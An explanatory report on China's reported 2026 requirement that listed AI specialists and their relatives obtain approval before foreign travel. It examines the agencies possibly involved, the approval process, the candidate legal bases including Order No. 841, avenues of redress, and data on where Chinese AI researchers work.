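People connected the approval requirement with Manus partly because Bloomberg reported it a month after the government blocked the company's sale. Beijing might also want to stop other start-ups from doing what Manus's founders did, which was to move the company abroad and then sell it to an American competitor. Founders who need official permission for every foreign trip would find such a move much harder to arrange.

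Still, Bloomberg's sources cautioned that the two were not necessarily linked, and the order of events supports this. Officials were already discouraging AI founders from visiting the United States in 2024, and DeepSeek staff could no longer use their passports freely from early 2025, months before Manus moved to Singapore. Fear that travelling experts might reveal secrets is enough to explain both measures.

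"Not necessarily" does not rule out a weaker link. The Manus sale may have persuaded officials to speed up or widen a requirement they were already planning. Because the requirement's starting date is unknown, it is unclear whether officials contacted the first people on the list before or after they contacted the Manus founders.

### May 2026: permission in place of notice

In 2025, an official might have advised an AI executive against attending a conference in California, and the executive would have had to report the plan and answer questions afterwards, but could still go. Under the May 2026 approval requirement, executives on the list had to get permission first. The reported rule covered foreign travel in general, so they would need approval even for a conference in a country friendly to China.

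DeepSeek staff had reportedly needed permission to travel since early 2025, but the parent company held their passports, and it is unclear whose approval counted. By contrast, government agencies imposed the requirement reported in May 2026, at more than one private company. Nusca likewise saw the focus on AI and the deeper reach into private business as new.

Judging by the reports, officials had also changed how they chose people. The 2025 advice went to leading figures in the industry, and High-Flyer concentrated on research and development staff. The list reported in May 2026 was based instead on officials' assessment of each person. A researcher at Alibaba could now need permission to attend a conference while a teammate only had to report the trip, or perhaps didn't even have to do that.

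## Who decides, and how does approval work?

No published report names the body that decides whether someone on the list may travel. In May 2026, Bloomberg referred only to "government agencies" and "relevant authorities" in an article on Bloomberg Law, and Ghosh's report for Reuters was no more specific. In September, Bloomberg wrote in an article carried by The Business Times that some executives' relatives needed approval "from Beijing".

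Journalists normally use "Beijing" to mean China's central government, so the September wording suggests that national officials approve relatives' trips, or at least that local officials can't do so alone. But the word can also refer loosely to the Chinese state, so Bloomberg may not have meant to identify a level of government. Bloomberg's use of the plural "agencies" in both stories is better evidence that more than one body takes part, though the agencies that tell people about the restrictions may not be the ones that grant permission.

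### Which agencies could be involved?

Several Chinese bodies have powers over travel or technology that would suit them to running the list, but no available evidence shows that any of them does. Their possible roles are inferences from their other work.

#### Border and security agencies

The National Immigration Administration, which answers to the Ministry of Public Security, checks passports at the border and enforces exit bans that other authorities decide on. It can also impose some bans itself. Song and Guan (2026), Han Kun lawyers who analyzed Order No. 841, explain that the agency can bar people from leaving for six months to three years after they have served administrative detention for certain offences, such as obtaining travel documents by fraud.

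The immigration agency is the only candidate that a news outlet has linked directly to the measures. In June 2026 MLex attributed them to the agency under its other name, the Exit-Entry Administration under the Ministry of Public Security. Even if MLex was right, the agency could have issued the measures without choosing who they cover. Immigration officers have no obvious way to judge whether a researcher's work on training models is critical to the country, so another body probably supplies the names.

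No report connects the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, with the AI list, but its remit fits the reported aim of preventing leaks. Under the counter-espionage law, as revised in 2023, the ministry can stop a citizen from leaving China for a set period if the person might endanger national security once abroad. Like the list, this power is based on what someone might do. Bloomberg's September phrase "paramount to state security" is weak evidence of the ministry's involvement, because "state security" and "national security" translate the same Chinese term.

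#### Economic ministries

Bloomberg faxed a request for comment to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology in May. Reporters send such requests to whichever body oversees an industry, so the fax doesn't show that the ministry decides who may travel.

The industry ministry has a leading role in AI policy. It comes first among the eight bodies that issued MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which also include the commerce and education ministries, the internet regulator and the economic planning agency. None of the eight is a police or intelligence body, as one would expect for a manufacturing plan. The ministry's officials would be well placed to advise on which companies and specialists matter most, though nobody has reported that they do so for the list.

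The Ministry of Commerce has a closer link to travel because it is one of the bodies that can impose exit bans for technology trade violations under Order No. 841. But those bans are for people engaged in illegal activities, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). The ministry's request for the names of rare earth specialists, reportedly made in 2025, is more like the AI travel rule because officials wanted to know who held valuable knowledge, whether or not they had done anything wrong.

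In October 2026 Beijing also proposed further export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, AI agents and computing clusters, according to ChinaTechNews in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The article does not name a ministry, but the commerce ministry has long administered controls on technology exports. If the proposal takes effect, the officials who administer it will need to know which technologies a company holds, and could easily learn which employees understand them.

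The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, has had the most visible dealings with private AI firms in 2026. It summoned the Manus founders in March, though the account relayed by Bloomberg Government does not identify the agency that barred them from leaving. The Next Web reported that in late April the commission and several other agencies gave leading AI firms instructions about American funding. Both interventions were about foreign investment, and neither shows that the commission approves travel.

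The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, according to a September report by the technology site Gizmodo, relayed by InternetUA. It suspected them of passing their users' queries to Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. The inquiry concerned data, and nothing links it to travel.

#### Local governments and the Communist Party

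Local officials have the best-documented contact with AI staff over travel, since they delivered the 2025 warnings described in GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*. Osawa and Liu reported that Zhejiang's government was also screening DeepSeek's potential investors. Officials who work this closely with a company would be a natural choice to deliver notices or collect applications. A central body might still have to approve trips, which would fit the September reference to Beijing.

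Communist Party personnel departments manage the careers and foreign travel of officials and many senior managers at state-owned enterprises. They have less influence over private companies, whose owners appoint the managers. But many private firms have Party organisations, and Asia Times reported that staff in key rare earth posts had to tell their Party organisation before a child went abroad to study. No report mentions the Party's personnel departments in connection with AI staff.

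Approval probably involves several government bodies rather than one agency. Chinese ministries often act together on AI, as they did over manufacturing in January and American funding in April. Economic officials could assess people, local officials could notify them, a security agency could decide on trips, and immigration authorities could check passports at the airport. This would explain why Bloomberg refers to "agencies" in the plural, but so would other ways of dividing the work.

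### The five steps of approval

For an approval requirement to work, officials must at least assess a person, notify them, receive an application, decide on it and enforce the decision at the border. Bloomberg's sources described the early steps in some detail but said almost nothing about the final ones.

| Step | What Bloomberg's sources described | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Officials judge how critical a person is to the country. | Which body judges, and what information it uses |
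| Notification | Agencies tell people about the restrictions. | Whether anyone receives a written notice |
| Application | People need approval before they go abroad. | The form, the office that receives it and the deadline |
| Decision | The requirement is not an outright ban, so officials can say yes. | Grounds for refusal, waiting times and conditions |
| Enforcement | Nothing | How border officers would recognise someone on the list |

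#### Assessment and notification

Officials can't easily tell from outside a company who designed a model and who only used it. They would need information from employers, research papers or other experts. In the rare earth industry, the commerce ministry reportedly asked companies for this information. A similar request to AI companies would give managers some influence over the list, and they might be tempted to name the researchers they most feared losing to a competitor. There are no reports that officials have made such a request, or that companies can object to a listing.

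Judging by InternetUA's summary of the September report, officials seem to have told specialists, but not their families, that the requirement had been extended to relatives. A spouse might therefore learn of it from the specialist. If the spouse then travelled without permission, it is unclear whether the authorities would hold the spouse or the specialist responsible.

#### Application

Nobody has published an application form or described filling one in, so it is unclear whether people apply directly to a government office or through their employer, and whether one approval can cover several trips. Bloomberg didn't mention any exemption for urgent travel, such as a visit to a dying parent overseas.

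It is also unclear whether the rule covers trips to Hong Kong, because Bloomberg wrote only of "overseas" travel and going "abroad". Many mainland companies have offices or investors there, and mainland residents pass through border control to reach it. Song and Guan show that the rules for public officials treat private trips to Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan much like trips to other countries.

The employer's role is equally unclear. Song and Guan advise technology companies to include foreign travel in their export control checks, keep written records, and set clear limits on what each traveller may discuss. They recommend particular care with research staff in AI, integrated circuits and quantum technology. This is legal advice on avoiding violations, and it doesn't show that companies must vet trips under the approval requirement. But a company that followed it would already have much of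 the information an official might want about a trip.

#### Decision

No published report describes any application under the requirement, approved or refused, so we can't tell how strict the system is. Reports that staff need approval would fit a system in which officials approve nearly every trip and use the applications mainly to monitor people, or one in which they refuse so often that few people apply.

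The closest case to a refusal came in 2024, when an AI founder cancelled a trip to the United States on Beijing's instructions. RNZ (2025) does not mention an application, so the founder may never have asked for permission.

A refusal under the current requirement might leave little record. An official could tell an applicant by telephone that the timing was bad, or not reply before the flight. People who want permission for their next trip have good reason not to complain to a journalist about the last one. The lack of reported refusals is therefore weak evidence that refusals are rare. Successful applicants have just as little reason to speak publicly.

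Officials could also attach conditions to an approval, such as the briefing they reportedly expected from executives after each trip in 2025. They could require travelers to avoid certain meetings or leave their work laptops at home. Bloomberg's sources mentioned none of these conditions.

China has been more open about approving exports of AI models than about approving travel by AI staff. *China won't stop its AI from going global* reported that on 22 October 2026 Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. The account also explained that the proposed export restrictions would not cover foreign users who reach a Chinese model through a website or app. Companies can therefore find out at least roughly what the authorities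 want to control, but researchers who need permission to travel have no comparable public explanation.

#### Enforcement and removal

Bloomberg's sources did not say what would happen if someone on the list went to the airport without permission. The authorities might have given the person's name to the immigration agency, so that an officer would see an alert and stop them. An employer or official could be holding the person's passport. Or there could be no physical barrier, and people could be obeying because they fear for their careers or companies.

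According to Song and Guan, travelling without the employer's approval is generally an internal disciplinary matter for public officials, and border officers can enforce a restriction only after a competent authority has formally imposed it and notified the immigration authorities. If the same principle applied to the AI list, an official's warning alone would not justify stopping someone at passport control. It is unclear whether officers would follow that principle when faced with a well-known AI founder.

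It is also unknown how a person could get off the list, and nobody has reported an expiry date for listings. Among the published exit bans in Order No. 841, some have a maximum of three years, but those for technology trade violations have no fixed term.

### How the system for officials and state-firm executives works

China already has a well-established system for controlling foreign travel by civil servants, managers of state-owned enterprises and others who perform public duties. Song and Guan write that whether someone counts as a public official depends mainly on their actual position and functions, not on the type of organisation they work for.

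The employer registers the names of these staff with the exit-entry authorities. When one of them applies for an ordinary passport, the authorities ask for proof that the employer agrees. The employer's personnel department then keeps the passport between approved trips. Classified personnel need approval under separate rules.

The employer's approval does not guarantee that someone can leave. Another authority can still impose an exit ban, for instance because of a criminal investigation, and the immigration authorities will enforce it. An employer that holds an employee's passport has not imposed an exit ban, although the employee may be just as unable to travel.

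The rules are milder for officials' families than for the families of AI executives. Some officials must report a spouse's or child's move abroad, foreign nationality or permanent residence, according to Song and Guan. AI executives' relatives need permission even for a short trip.

The government could use parts of this system for private AI staff. Registering the listed names with the exit-entry authorities would be simple and would let border officers recognise them. Private firms could also hold their employees' passports, as the reports about DeepSeek in 2025 suggest.

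Other parts would be harder to transfer. The system for officials relies on an employer that belongs to the state or is controlled by it, and whose personnel department is used to vetting trips. A start-up with 50 staff may have no such department. Its interests also differ from the government's, since it may want its best researcher at a foreign conference to recruit people and meet customers.

An executive at a state-owned enterprise has superiors who can approve or refuse a trip, but the founder of a private company may answer to nobody inside it. If the company decided, such a founder would be approving their own travel. Founders were among the first people notified, so unless officials accept this, at least some decisions must come from outside the company.

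The penalties differ too. According to Song and Guan, officials who break the rules on foreign residence or nationality can lose their posts, and may also be liable for keeping travel documents they should have handed in. Private researchers don't hold public posts, so they can't be dismissed from one. The authorities could instead put pressure on their company, which needs licences and good relations with regulators, but there are no reports that they have threatened this.

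Some people may fall under both systems. An AI company's chief scientist might also be a professor at a state university that keeps staff passports. That person would need both the university's consent and approval under the list, and it is unknown whether the two offices would consult each other.

### An invitation to Singapore

Suppose a researcher at a private AI company is on the list and is invited to present a paper in Singapore in two months.

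Officials assessed the researcher before the invitation arrived. They reportedly judge people by their importance to the country, and presumably judged this researcher the same way. What they knew about the researcher's work is unknown.

The researcher knows about the requirement because an agency got in touch. Bloomberg reported that researchers were among those notified. It is unknown whether the agency also told the company. If it did not, the researcher may have to explain to a manager why they can't yet accept the invitation.

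The researcher reportedly needs permission before leaving. They presumably must say where they are going, when and why, because officials could hardly decide without knowing this. It is not known which office receives the request, whether it would want to see the paper, or whether two months would be enough time.

Officials can reportedly approve the trip, but how they would weigh it is unknown. The 2025 advice concerned the United States and its allies, and Singapore is not a US treaty ally. But Manus moved to Singapore before its sale to Meta, and researchers from American companies would probably attend the conference. Getting no answer presumably has the same effect as a refusal, since the researcher needs approval before the flight.

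What would happen at passport control is unknown. A researcher with permission could presumably leave unless another authority had imposed an exit ban. One without permission might be stopped, or might leave and face questions later. Calling the trip a holiday would not remove the need for approval, because the reported requirement covers foreign travel in general. If the researcher also needed a new passport, giving a false reason on the application could lead the authorities to refuse the passport or deny exit under Order No. 841.

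The researcher could instead present the paper by video, or ask a co-author who is not on the list to go. Neither would need approval under the travel restriction Bloomberg described. Export controls could still apply, and Song and Guan tell companies to consider whether remote access or a conversation could count as sending controlled technology abroad. A talk about published results would carry little risk, but answering a question about how the company trained its unreleased model might carry more, even by video from Hangzhou.

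## Does any published law authorise the list?

No published Chinese law mentions a list of important AI specialists or requires them to get approval before each trip. But officials could claim authority under a broad clause in China's main law on leaving the country, which lets central government departments stop people from leaving if they may endanger national security. Two other texts fit less well: the State Secrets Law, which covers people in classified posts, and Order No. 841, which mainly covers people who have broken a rule. Bloomberg's sources did not mention which law, if any, officials relied on, so linking the list to any of these laws is an inference from their wording.

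### Article 12 of the exit law

The National People's Congress' *Exit and Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012), in force since July 2013, is the basic statute on crossing China's borders. Article 3 commits the state to protecting citizens' legitimate rights and interests in leaving and entering the country. Article 12 sets out six situations in which a citizen may not leave. Most have no obvious connection with AI staff. They concern, for example, people without valid documents, criminal suspects, and people a court has barred from leaving over an unsettled civil case.

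Item 5 is much broader. It applies to citizens who "may endanger national security or interests" if "competent departments under the State Council" decide that they may not leave. The person need not have broken any law. *Exit regulation in the People's Republic of China* (Lili Song, 2022) found no authoritative definition of "endanger", "national security or interest" or the competent departments. *841 号令深度解读* (宋 and 管, 2026), the Chinese version of a note by two Han Kun lawyers on Order No. 841, calls item 5 a blanket authorisation.

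Officials could fairly easily justify the list under this clause. They could argue that someone who knows how China's best models work might reveal secrets abroad or join a foreign competitor, and so may endanger national interests. They could then cite the person's importance as evidence of how much damage their departure could do.

Departments have used item 5 widely. According to Lili Song, they have barred political dissidents, independent economists and academics from going abroad, as well as human rights lawyers and their families. Officials who wanted to use the clause to control the travel of an AI executive's spouse would therefore have a precedent.

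However, item 5 lets departments stop people from leaving, but doesn't require anyone to ask permission. A citizen with a passport and a visa can leave unless a department has decided otherwise, whereas someone on the list reportedly has to stay until an official agrees to the trip. A government lawyer could reasonably argue that a department entitled to ban a person may let them travel with approval instead, but this only works if the department could have banned that person. Officials would need to have decided that the person may endanger national security or interests, and Bloomberg's sources described only a judgment that the person is important.

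China's 1985 law on citizens' exit and entry required people going abroad for private reasons to apply to their local police, who could approve the trip unless one of five exceptions applied. The 2012 law that replaced it has no general approval requirement, but it loosened the test for stopping someone on security grounds. Under the 1985 law, a department had to believe that the person's departure would harm national security or cause major losses to national interests. Now it is enough that the person may endanger national security or interests.

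Item 5 also gives the power to decide only to departments of the State Council, China's central government, so a city or provincial official could pass on a decision but not make one. The September reference to approval "from Beijing" would fit this limit.

Item 6, the last in Article 12, covers other situations set out in "laws or administrative regulations". As Lili Song explains, the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee makes laws, and the State Council makes administrative regulations. A ministry's internal notice is neither, so it could not create a new ground for stopping people under item 6. The counter-espionage law could count, but it too lets the Ministry of State Security ban people from leaving, not make them apply before every trip.

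The Passport Law has a similar gap. Article 13 bars the authorities from issuing a passport to anyone who a State Council department believes will undermine national security or cause major losses to the country's interests once abroad. Like item 5, it depends on a prediction, not on a past offence. Officials could use it to refuse a new passport when a researcher's runs out, but it doesn't require someone with a valid passport to ask permission before using it.

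### The State Secrets Law

Of the published laws, the State Secrets Law comes closest to the reported requirement in one respect, because it requires classified personnel to get approval from the relevant departments before going abroad. The authorities must refuse if they believe the trip will harm national security or cause major losses to national interests, which is close to the test in the 1985 exit law. The revised State Secrets Law took effect in May 2024, and revised implementing rules followed that September.

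People fall under these rules because of their posts. An organisation that handles state secrets identifies which posts involve those secrets and vets the people it wants to appoint. It then manages them in three grades (core, important and ordinary), based on how sensitive their work is. They receive training and sign a promise to keep secrets. When they leave the post, they enter a waiting period during which the rules restrict foreign travel and the jobs they can take. Its length depends on the grade, and for the most sensitive posts it can last years.

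Staff at a private AI company can be classified personnel. The law applies to companies as well as government bodies, and private firms with the necessary approval can do secret work for the government or the armed forces. An engineer at such a firm who builds a classified system for the military could therefore need permission to travel.

Information about a commercial product or process can also be a state secret. Asia Times described a 2023 case that the Ministry of State Security made public in April 2026. A manager at a Chinese rare earth company received eleven and a half years in prison for leaking state secrets to an employee of a foreign metals firm.

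But a company's confidential information, however valuable, becomes a state secret only if a body with the power to classify it does so. Most of what researchers at Alibaba or DeepSeek know about training models is presumably a trade secret, and nobody has reported that the authorities have classified it. DeepSeek also releases models openly, which would be hard to reconcile with classifying everything its researchers do.

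The list is also based on individuals rather than posts. Agencies contacted the specialists, whereas people in classified posts normally learn of their status from the employer that appoints them. And a chip executive's spouse does not hold a classified post just because the executive does.

Anyone on the list who holds a classified post would need approval even without the list. For the others, this law could support the requirement only after officials classified the information those people work with and designated their posts as classified.

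### Order No. 841

Many readers connected the list with Order No. 841 because the order is new and part of it concerns technology. The State Council published it on 31 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), its aims include standardising exit and entry procedures and safeguarding "national sovereignty, security and development interests". Most of the order deals with other matters, such as travel warnings, false visa applications and the agencies that help people obtain documents.

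The third paragraph of Article 4 is the part that matters for AI staff. It applies to a citizen who breaks export control, technology trade or similar rules in ways that "may endanger national industrial security or technological security" (State Council, 2026). The commerce ministry and other central departments may then decide that the person cannot leave the country. Zhou points out in *China's new exit and entry regulation* (2026), a note for the law firm DLA Piper, that these bans have no fixed time limit, unlike the other two kinds in Article 4.

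Article 4 does not match the list because it requires a violation before a department can impose a ban, while the list is reportedly based on how critical a person is to the country. The article does not cover a chief scientist who has followed every rule, however important their work, but it could cover a junior employee who sends controlled technology to a foreign company, even if officials had never considered listing them.

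#### Han Kun's narrow reading

Song and Guan, the Han Kun lawyers, write that the order "does not introduce a completely new exit-approval regime" and that the authorities may not stop a person from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. On this reading, a department could not bar a researcher from travelling just because they work on AI at DeepSeek.

The Chinese version is more limited on both points. In it, 宋 and 管 write that the order adds no new "general" (普遍性) exit approval, which would not rule out an approval requirement for a small group, though the order does not create one. The sentence about occupation and employer comes right after the conditions for the technology ban, and in Chinese it reads as a limit on that ban. It is therefore weak evidence about what a department may do under item 5 of the exit law, which does not require a violation.

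The note is also a law firm's advice to clients and does not bind any ministry. Its reading of the technology ban is still convincing because it follows the text closely.

#### Broader readings

Others have stressed how much discretion the order gives officials. CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises companies on trade security, mentions the Manus exit bans in its commentary *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026). It concludes that Article 4 now gives a clear legal basis for stopping people whenever they might threaten national security, even if they have not broken export control or similar rules.

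CISTEC's description goes further than the wording allows. Its own translation of the technology paragraph includes the requirement of a violation. The paragraph on conduct abroad also requires "unlawful or criminal activities", and the remaining paragraph applies to people who have already served administrative detention for border offences. CISTEC's description fits item 5 of the exit law much better, and item 5 had been in force for 13 years when the order appeared.

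A columnist who writes as "Xinghe Duke", quoted in Asia Times, argued more carefully that "may endanger" lets the authorities act before any harm is done. This is right, but "may" applies only to the harm. A department does not have to show that a leak damaged Chinese industry, but someone must still have broken the rules.

*出境入境管理的新变化与实务提示* (陈, 段 and 解, 2026), by another team at Han Kun, connects Article 4 with separate outbound investment rules that took effect on 1 July. Those rules forbid moving banned technology out of China by sending technical staff abroad, giving technical guidance across borders or arranging training there. If an AI technique were on the banned list, an engineer who explained it to colleagues at a foreign subsidiary could break the rules without carrying any documents.

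Article 4 doesn't require a court to confirm the breach. For border offences, the immigration authorities can impose a ban only after the person has served administrative detention. The technology paragraph has no such requirement, so a department could apparently decide for itself that someone broke the rules. HRIC (2026), the weekly brief of the advocacy group Human Rights in China, similarly criticised the bans for conduct abroad, which involve no court, charges or defence.

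An official determined to stop a particular AI specialist from travelling might therefore find a violation and use the order against that person. But the order would not authorise a standing list of people who have to ask before every trip, most of whom nobody has accused of anything.

#### Timing, and reports that got it wrong

The order cannot have given officials the power to impose the requirement in May, because the State Council published it about two months later. It took effect on 15 September, according to CNA's *China's new tech, national security exit-entry rules take effect* (2026), published that day.

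The dates alone don't show whether the order authorises the extension to relatives, because Bloomberg reported the extension on 28 September, when the order had been in force for almost two weeks. But the order's text fits relatives even less well, because a spouse who wants a short holiday has not broken export control rules. Bloomberg treated the extension and the order as separate, and so did some summaries of its report. 黃 introduced the order with "meanwhile", and the Korean article by 정 mentioned it only at the end, as a related development.

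吳 calls the order the legal source (法源) of the later tightening, but that claim works only if the violation is left out. 星島日報 draws a looser connection, describing the curbs as working together with the September rules. The two may well belong to one policy of keeping technology in China, but a shared purpose would not give officials legal authority for the curbs.

Several reports that did not discuss the list's legal basis also omitted the condition that a person must have broken the rules, or made it optional. AFP wrote of exit bans on people "deemed to endanger" industrial or technological security. Asia Times put "or" between breaking the rules and endangering security, although both conditions must apply. A reader of either article could easily conclude that the order covers anyone with valuable knowledge, which would look like a legal basis for the list.

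*Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a Globe and Mail report, also begins with people "deemed a risk", but then quotes the fuller wording from the state-run China Daily. It correctly dates the curbs on AI engineers to before the order.

*China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime*, by the law firm CMS, describes the order's effect more accurately. It says the order and the outbound investment rules together provide an "express legal basis" for limiting travel in cases involving technology exports. An AI specialist could be involved in such a case, but being on the list does not mean they are.

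### What could a covered person do?

A person's options depend on whether officials have formally decided that they may not leave. If so, Article 6 of the order requires the deciding authority to tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis, and how to seek redress. The person can then sue or request administrative reconsideration, a review within the government. If a central department made the decision, the same department conducts the review. The deadlines are normally 60 days to request a review and six months to sue. 宋 and 管 advise anyone who receives a ban to check who made it and on what grounds, and to work out these deadlines promptly.

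Under an exception in Article 6, the authority does not have to notify the person if doing so could affect national security, a criminal investigation or "similar matters". A ban on an AI specialist would almost certainly rest on national security, so officials could often use the exception. Border officers may tell the person only what the deciding authority's notice contains. A researcher stopped at the airport might therefore never learn whether a department had found a violation or had relied on the exit law instead.

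Someone who has only heard that they need approval is in a weaker position, because no one has yet decided that they cannot leave. If officials then refuse a trip, the person could argue that the refusal is a decision under Article 6 and ask for it in writing. Officials might reply that they had only given advice. No one on the AI list is known to have tried this.

Lili Song, writing before the order, noted that a 1987 notice instructed the authorities to tell people about exit bans as early as possible, orally or in writing. In most cases, however, they only entered the name in the border control database. According to a Chinese scholar she cites, thousands of travellers at Shanghai's Pudong airport learned of their bans just before boarding. Some people could not sue because they could not find out which authority had banned them.

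She also describes a Shanghai case in which the police identified Zhao Qinjun as a suspect in a contract fraud and added him to an internal list of people not approved to leave. When he applied for a new passport, the exit-entry bureau refused because of the list. Zhao argued that nobody had charged him or even told him that he was a suspect. The court upheld the refusal. It declined to consider whether he belonged on the list and said he would have to challenge that elsewhere.

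An AI researcher could face the same problem. A court might agree to examine what a border officer or passport office did, but not the assessment that led to it. The comparison is imperfect because Zhao's case depended on a rule about criminal suspects, and Chinese courts do not have to follow earlier judgments.

A covered person could also challenge the legal basis. Some Chinese scholars argue that an exit ban restricts personal liberty, and that under China's Legislation Law only the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee can authorise such a restriction. If they are right, even Order No. 841 is open to doubt, and an unpublished list without a statute to support it would be even harder to defend. Officials would then probably rely on item 5 of the exit law, which the Standing Committee passed. The dispute would then be over whether an important person "may endanger" the country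 by travelling, which the law leaves to the departments to decide.

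## What are the arguments for and against choosing people individually?

The main argument for choosing people individually is that a few members of a research team may hold most of the knowledge worth protecting. A rule based on rank or employer would miss some of them and restrict many colleagues who know much less. The main argument against it is that AI staff can't predict whom officials will choose, so ambitious people have a reason to leave China before anyone considers them important. No published study appears to have measured the requirement's effects, so both sides rely on reasoning and older data about where researchers work.

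### Protecting what a few people know

Bloomberg's sources did not explain why officials assess people one by one, but published Chinese rules show that officials are concerned about knowledge that leaves with a person. The July 2026 rules on outbound investment, for example, cover banned technology that leaves with technical staff. heise online likewise wrote that the travel curbs take a logic that had so far centred on chips and apply it to people.

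Officials might prefer individual selection because some staff contribute much more to a company's models than others, as the credits on DeepSeek's research papers suggest. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) studied the 223 people who appear on the company's first five papers. Only 31 contributed to all five. The paper on the R1 model listed 194 contributors but named only 18 as core contributors. Another paper's 156 contributors included 31 people who labelled data and 18 who worked in business and compliance. A rule for the whole company would restrict the data labellers as tightly as the people who designed the models.

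Academic standing would not reliably identify the key people either. The 31 regular contributors averaged 1,554 citations, but half had 501 or fewer, so a few well-known researchers raised the average. A rule for current employees could also miss people. DeepSeek reportedly had about 130 staff in March 2025, far fewer than the number of contributors, which suggests that some had left or worked elsewhere.

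Officials could solve part of this problem by basing the rule on type of work. DeepSeek's V3 paper lists its 197 authors by function, with 148 in research and engineering. If officials restricted that whole group, everyone in it would know the rule applied to them. But the rule would cover about eight times as many people as one limited to the 18 core contributors to R1.

Selecting people by importance can also miss some who have access to secrets. A junior engineer whom officials would never list may be able to copy an unreleased model's files, and controlling a senior colleague's travel does not prevent that. Individual selection makes the most sense for protecting knowledge that people carry in their heads.

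### Not knowing who is next

The reported test has no published criteria, so it is a fairly direct inference that researchers can't tell whether a promotion or a successful paper will put them on the list. If the rule were based on rank, they could see which promotion would bring travel limits and decide whether to accept it.

A researcher who wants to keep travelling might turn down a leading role or ask a company to leave their name off a paper. DeepSeek's "core contributor" label is an honour, but it could now also help an official decide which staff are important. There are no known reports of anyone avoiding credit for this reason, but people who did so would be unlikely to say so publicly.

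Officials could reply that publishing clear criteria would undermine the rule. If they announced that leading the training of a major model would put someone on the list, an engineer could leave the country just before taking the job. Foreign recruiters and intelligence services would also learn which people Beijing valued most.

This is a reasonable defence of keeping the names and the exact test secret, but a much weaker one for having no published procedure. Officials could explain how to apply for a trip, how long a decision takes and how to challenge a listing without revealing who is on the list.

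### Hiring and keeping staff

Bloomberg warned in its May report, *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, that the restrictions "risk undermining" Chinese AI companies' ability to recruit and retain people. This was Bloomberg's own analysis, not a claim by its sources. Nusca and heise online made the same prediction within days, before anyone could have observed an effect on hiring.

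Nusca also quoted Damien Ma, director of the research centre Carnegie China, who said that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent. Ma said this to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao earlier in May, apparently before Bloomberg published its story, so he was commenting on retention in general, not on the approval requirement.

Any travel restriction, including one based on rank, could deter recruits. Individual selection might deter fewer because it restricts fewer people, or it might deter more because any talented applicant could be listed later. Which effect is larger depends on how long the list is and how often officials refuse trips, and neither is public.

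Companies can offer something in return. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese AI and chip firms are giving engineers shares to keep them. Moving to another Chinese AI company would probably not get anyone off the list, so the greater risk is to the industry as a whole, if talented people choose another field or another country.

Replacing them with foreigners would be difficult. China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous research grants over the past two years but still has trouble attracting researchers from abroad, according to *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Straits Times. A foreign scientist with an offer from a Chinese laboratory might reasonably ask whether the list covers foreigners.

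### Where Chinese AI researchers work

The damage from travel limits depends partly on how readily the affected people would move abroad. Several studies have traced the careers of Chinese AI researchers, but all of their data on where people work predates Bloomberg's May report.

#### Conference authors

The largest study is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. They looked at the 25,677 researchers whose papers NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, accepted for its 2025 meeting. Ma and Yang traced 10,280 of them, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). These researchers had reported their own career histories on the website that NeurIPS uses for submissions, as Stan explains.

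Ma and Yang counted researchers as coming from the country where they earned their first degree. By that measure, 57% came from China. Of those, 69% worked in China, up from 57% in 2022. Across the whole sample, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, compared with 27% and 46% in 2022.

Movement between China and the United States is still very uneven. There were 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every American-origin researcher in China. The study also reports that China had a net loss of 1,729 researchers in 2025. This seems to be the difference between the number who took their first degree in China and the number who worked there, rather than the number who left that year.

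The percentages also imply that more than nine in ten of the researchers working in China took their first degree there. This dependence on domestically educated researchers helps explain why officials want to keep them and why driving them away would harm China's AI research.

The sample covers only the 40% of authors whose careers Ma and Yang could trace, and Chinese and American authors may not be equally easy to trace. The two largest employers in the sample are Peking University and Tsinghua University, while the approval requirement reportedly targets private firms. Founders and executives, who are among the people notified, might not write any conference papers.

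A separate count by The Economist supports the broad trend. Half of the researchers presenting at the same conference had begun their careers in China, compared with 29% in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

#### DeepSeek's authors

The study by Zegart and Johnston is more relevant to the people on the list because it covers DeepSeek, a company that Bloomberg named. They used OpenAlex, an online catalogue of research publications, to find past and present employers or universities for 201 of DeepSeek's 223 contributors. Of these, 111 had been affiliated only with Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year. By 2025, 171 of the 201 were at Chinese institutions and 15 at American ones.

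The catalogue may have matched some DeepSeek contributors to other researchers of the same name. The current American affiliations it lists include a children's hospital and a drug company, which would be odd for people who build language models. Such errors would make the group look more international than it is, so the finding that most had never worked or studied abroad is probably still correct.

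In June 2026, the Hoover Institution published an update by the same two researchers that added DeepSeek's next two major papers. The group had grown to 356 people. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The same was true of only 10 of the 31 people in the core team, who contributed to all seven papers. The core team therefore seems to have more international experience than DeepSeek's other contributors. If officials list mainly the core team, they may be restricting the people most used to working across borders.

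#### Researchers who went to the United States

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) instead tracked people who had already left China. In a random sample of papers from NeurIPS 2019, 100 authors had Chinese first degrees and were studying or working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

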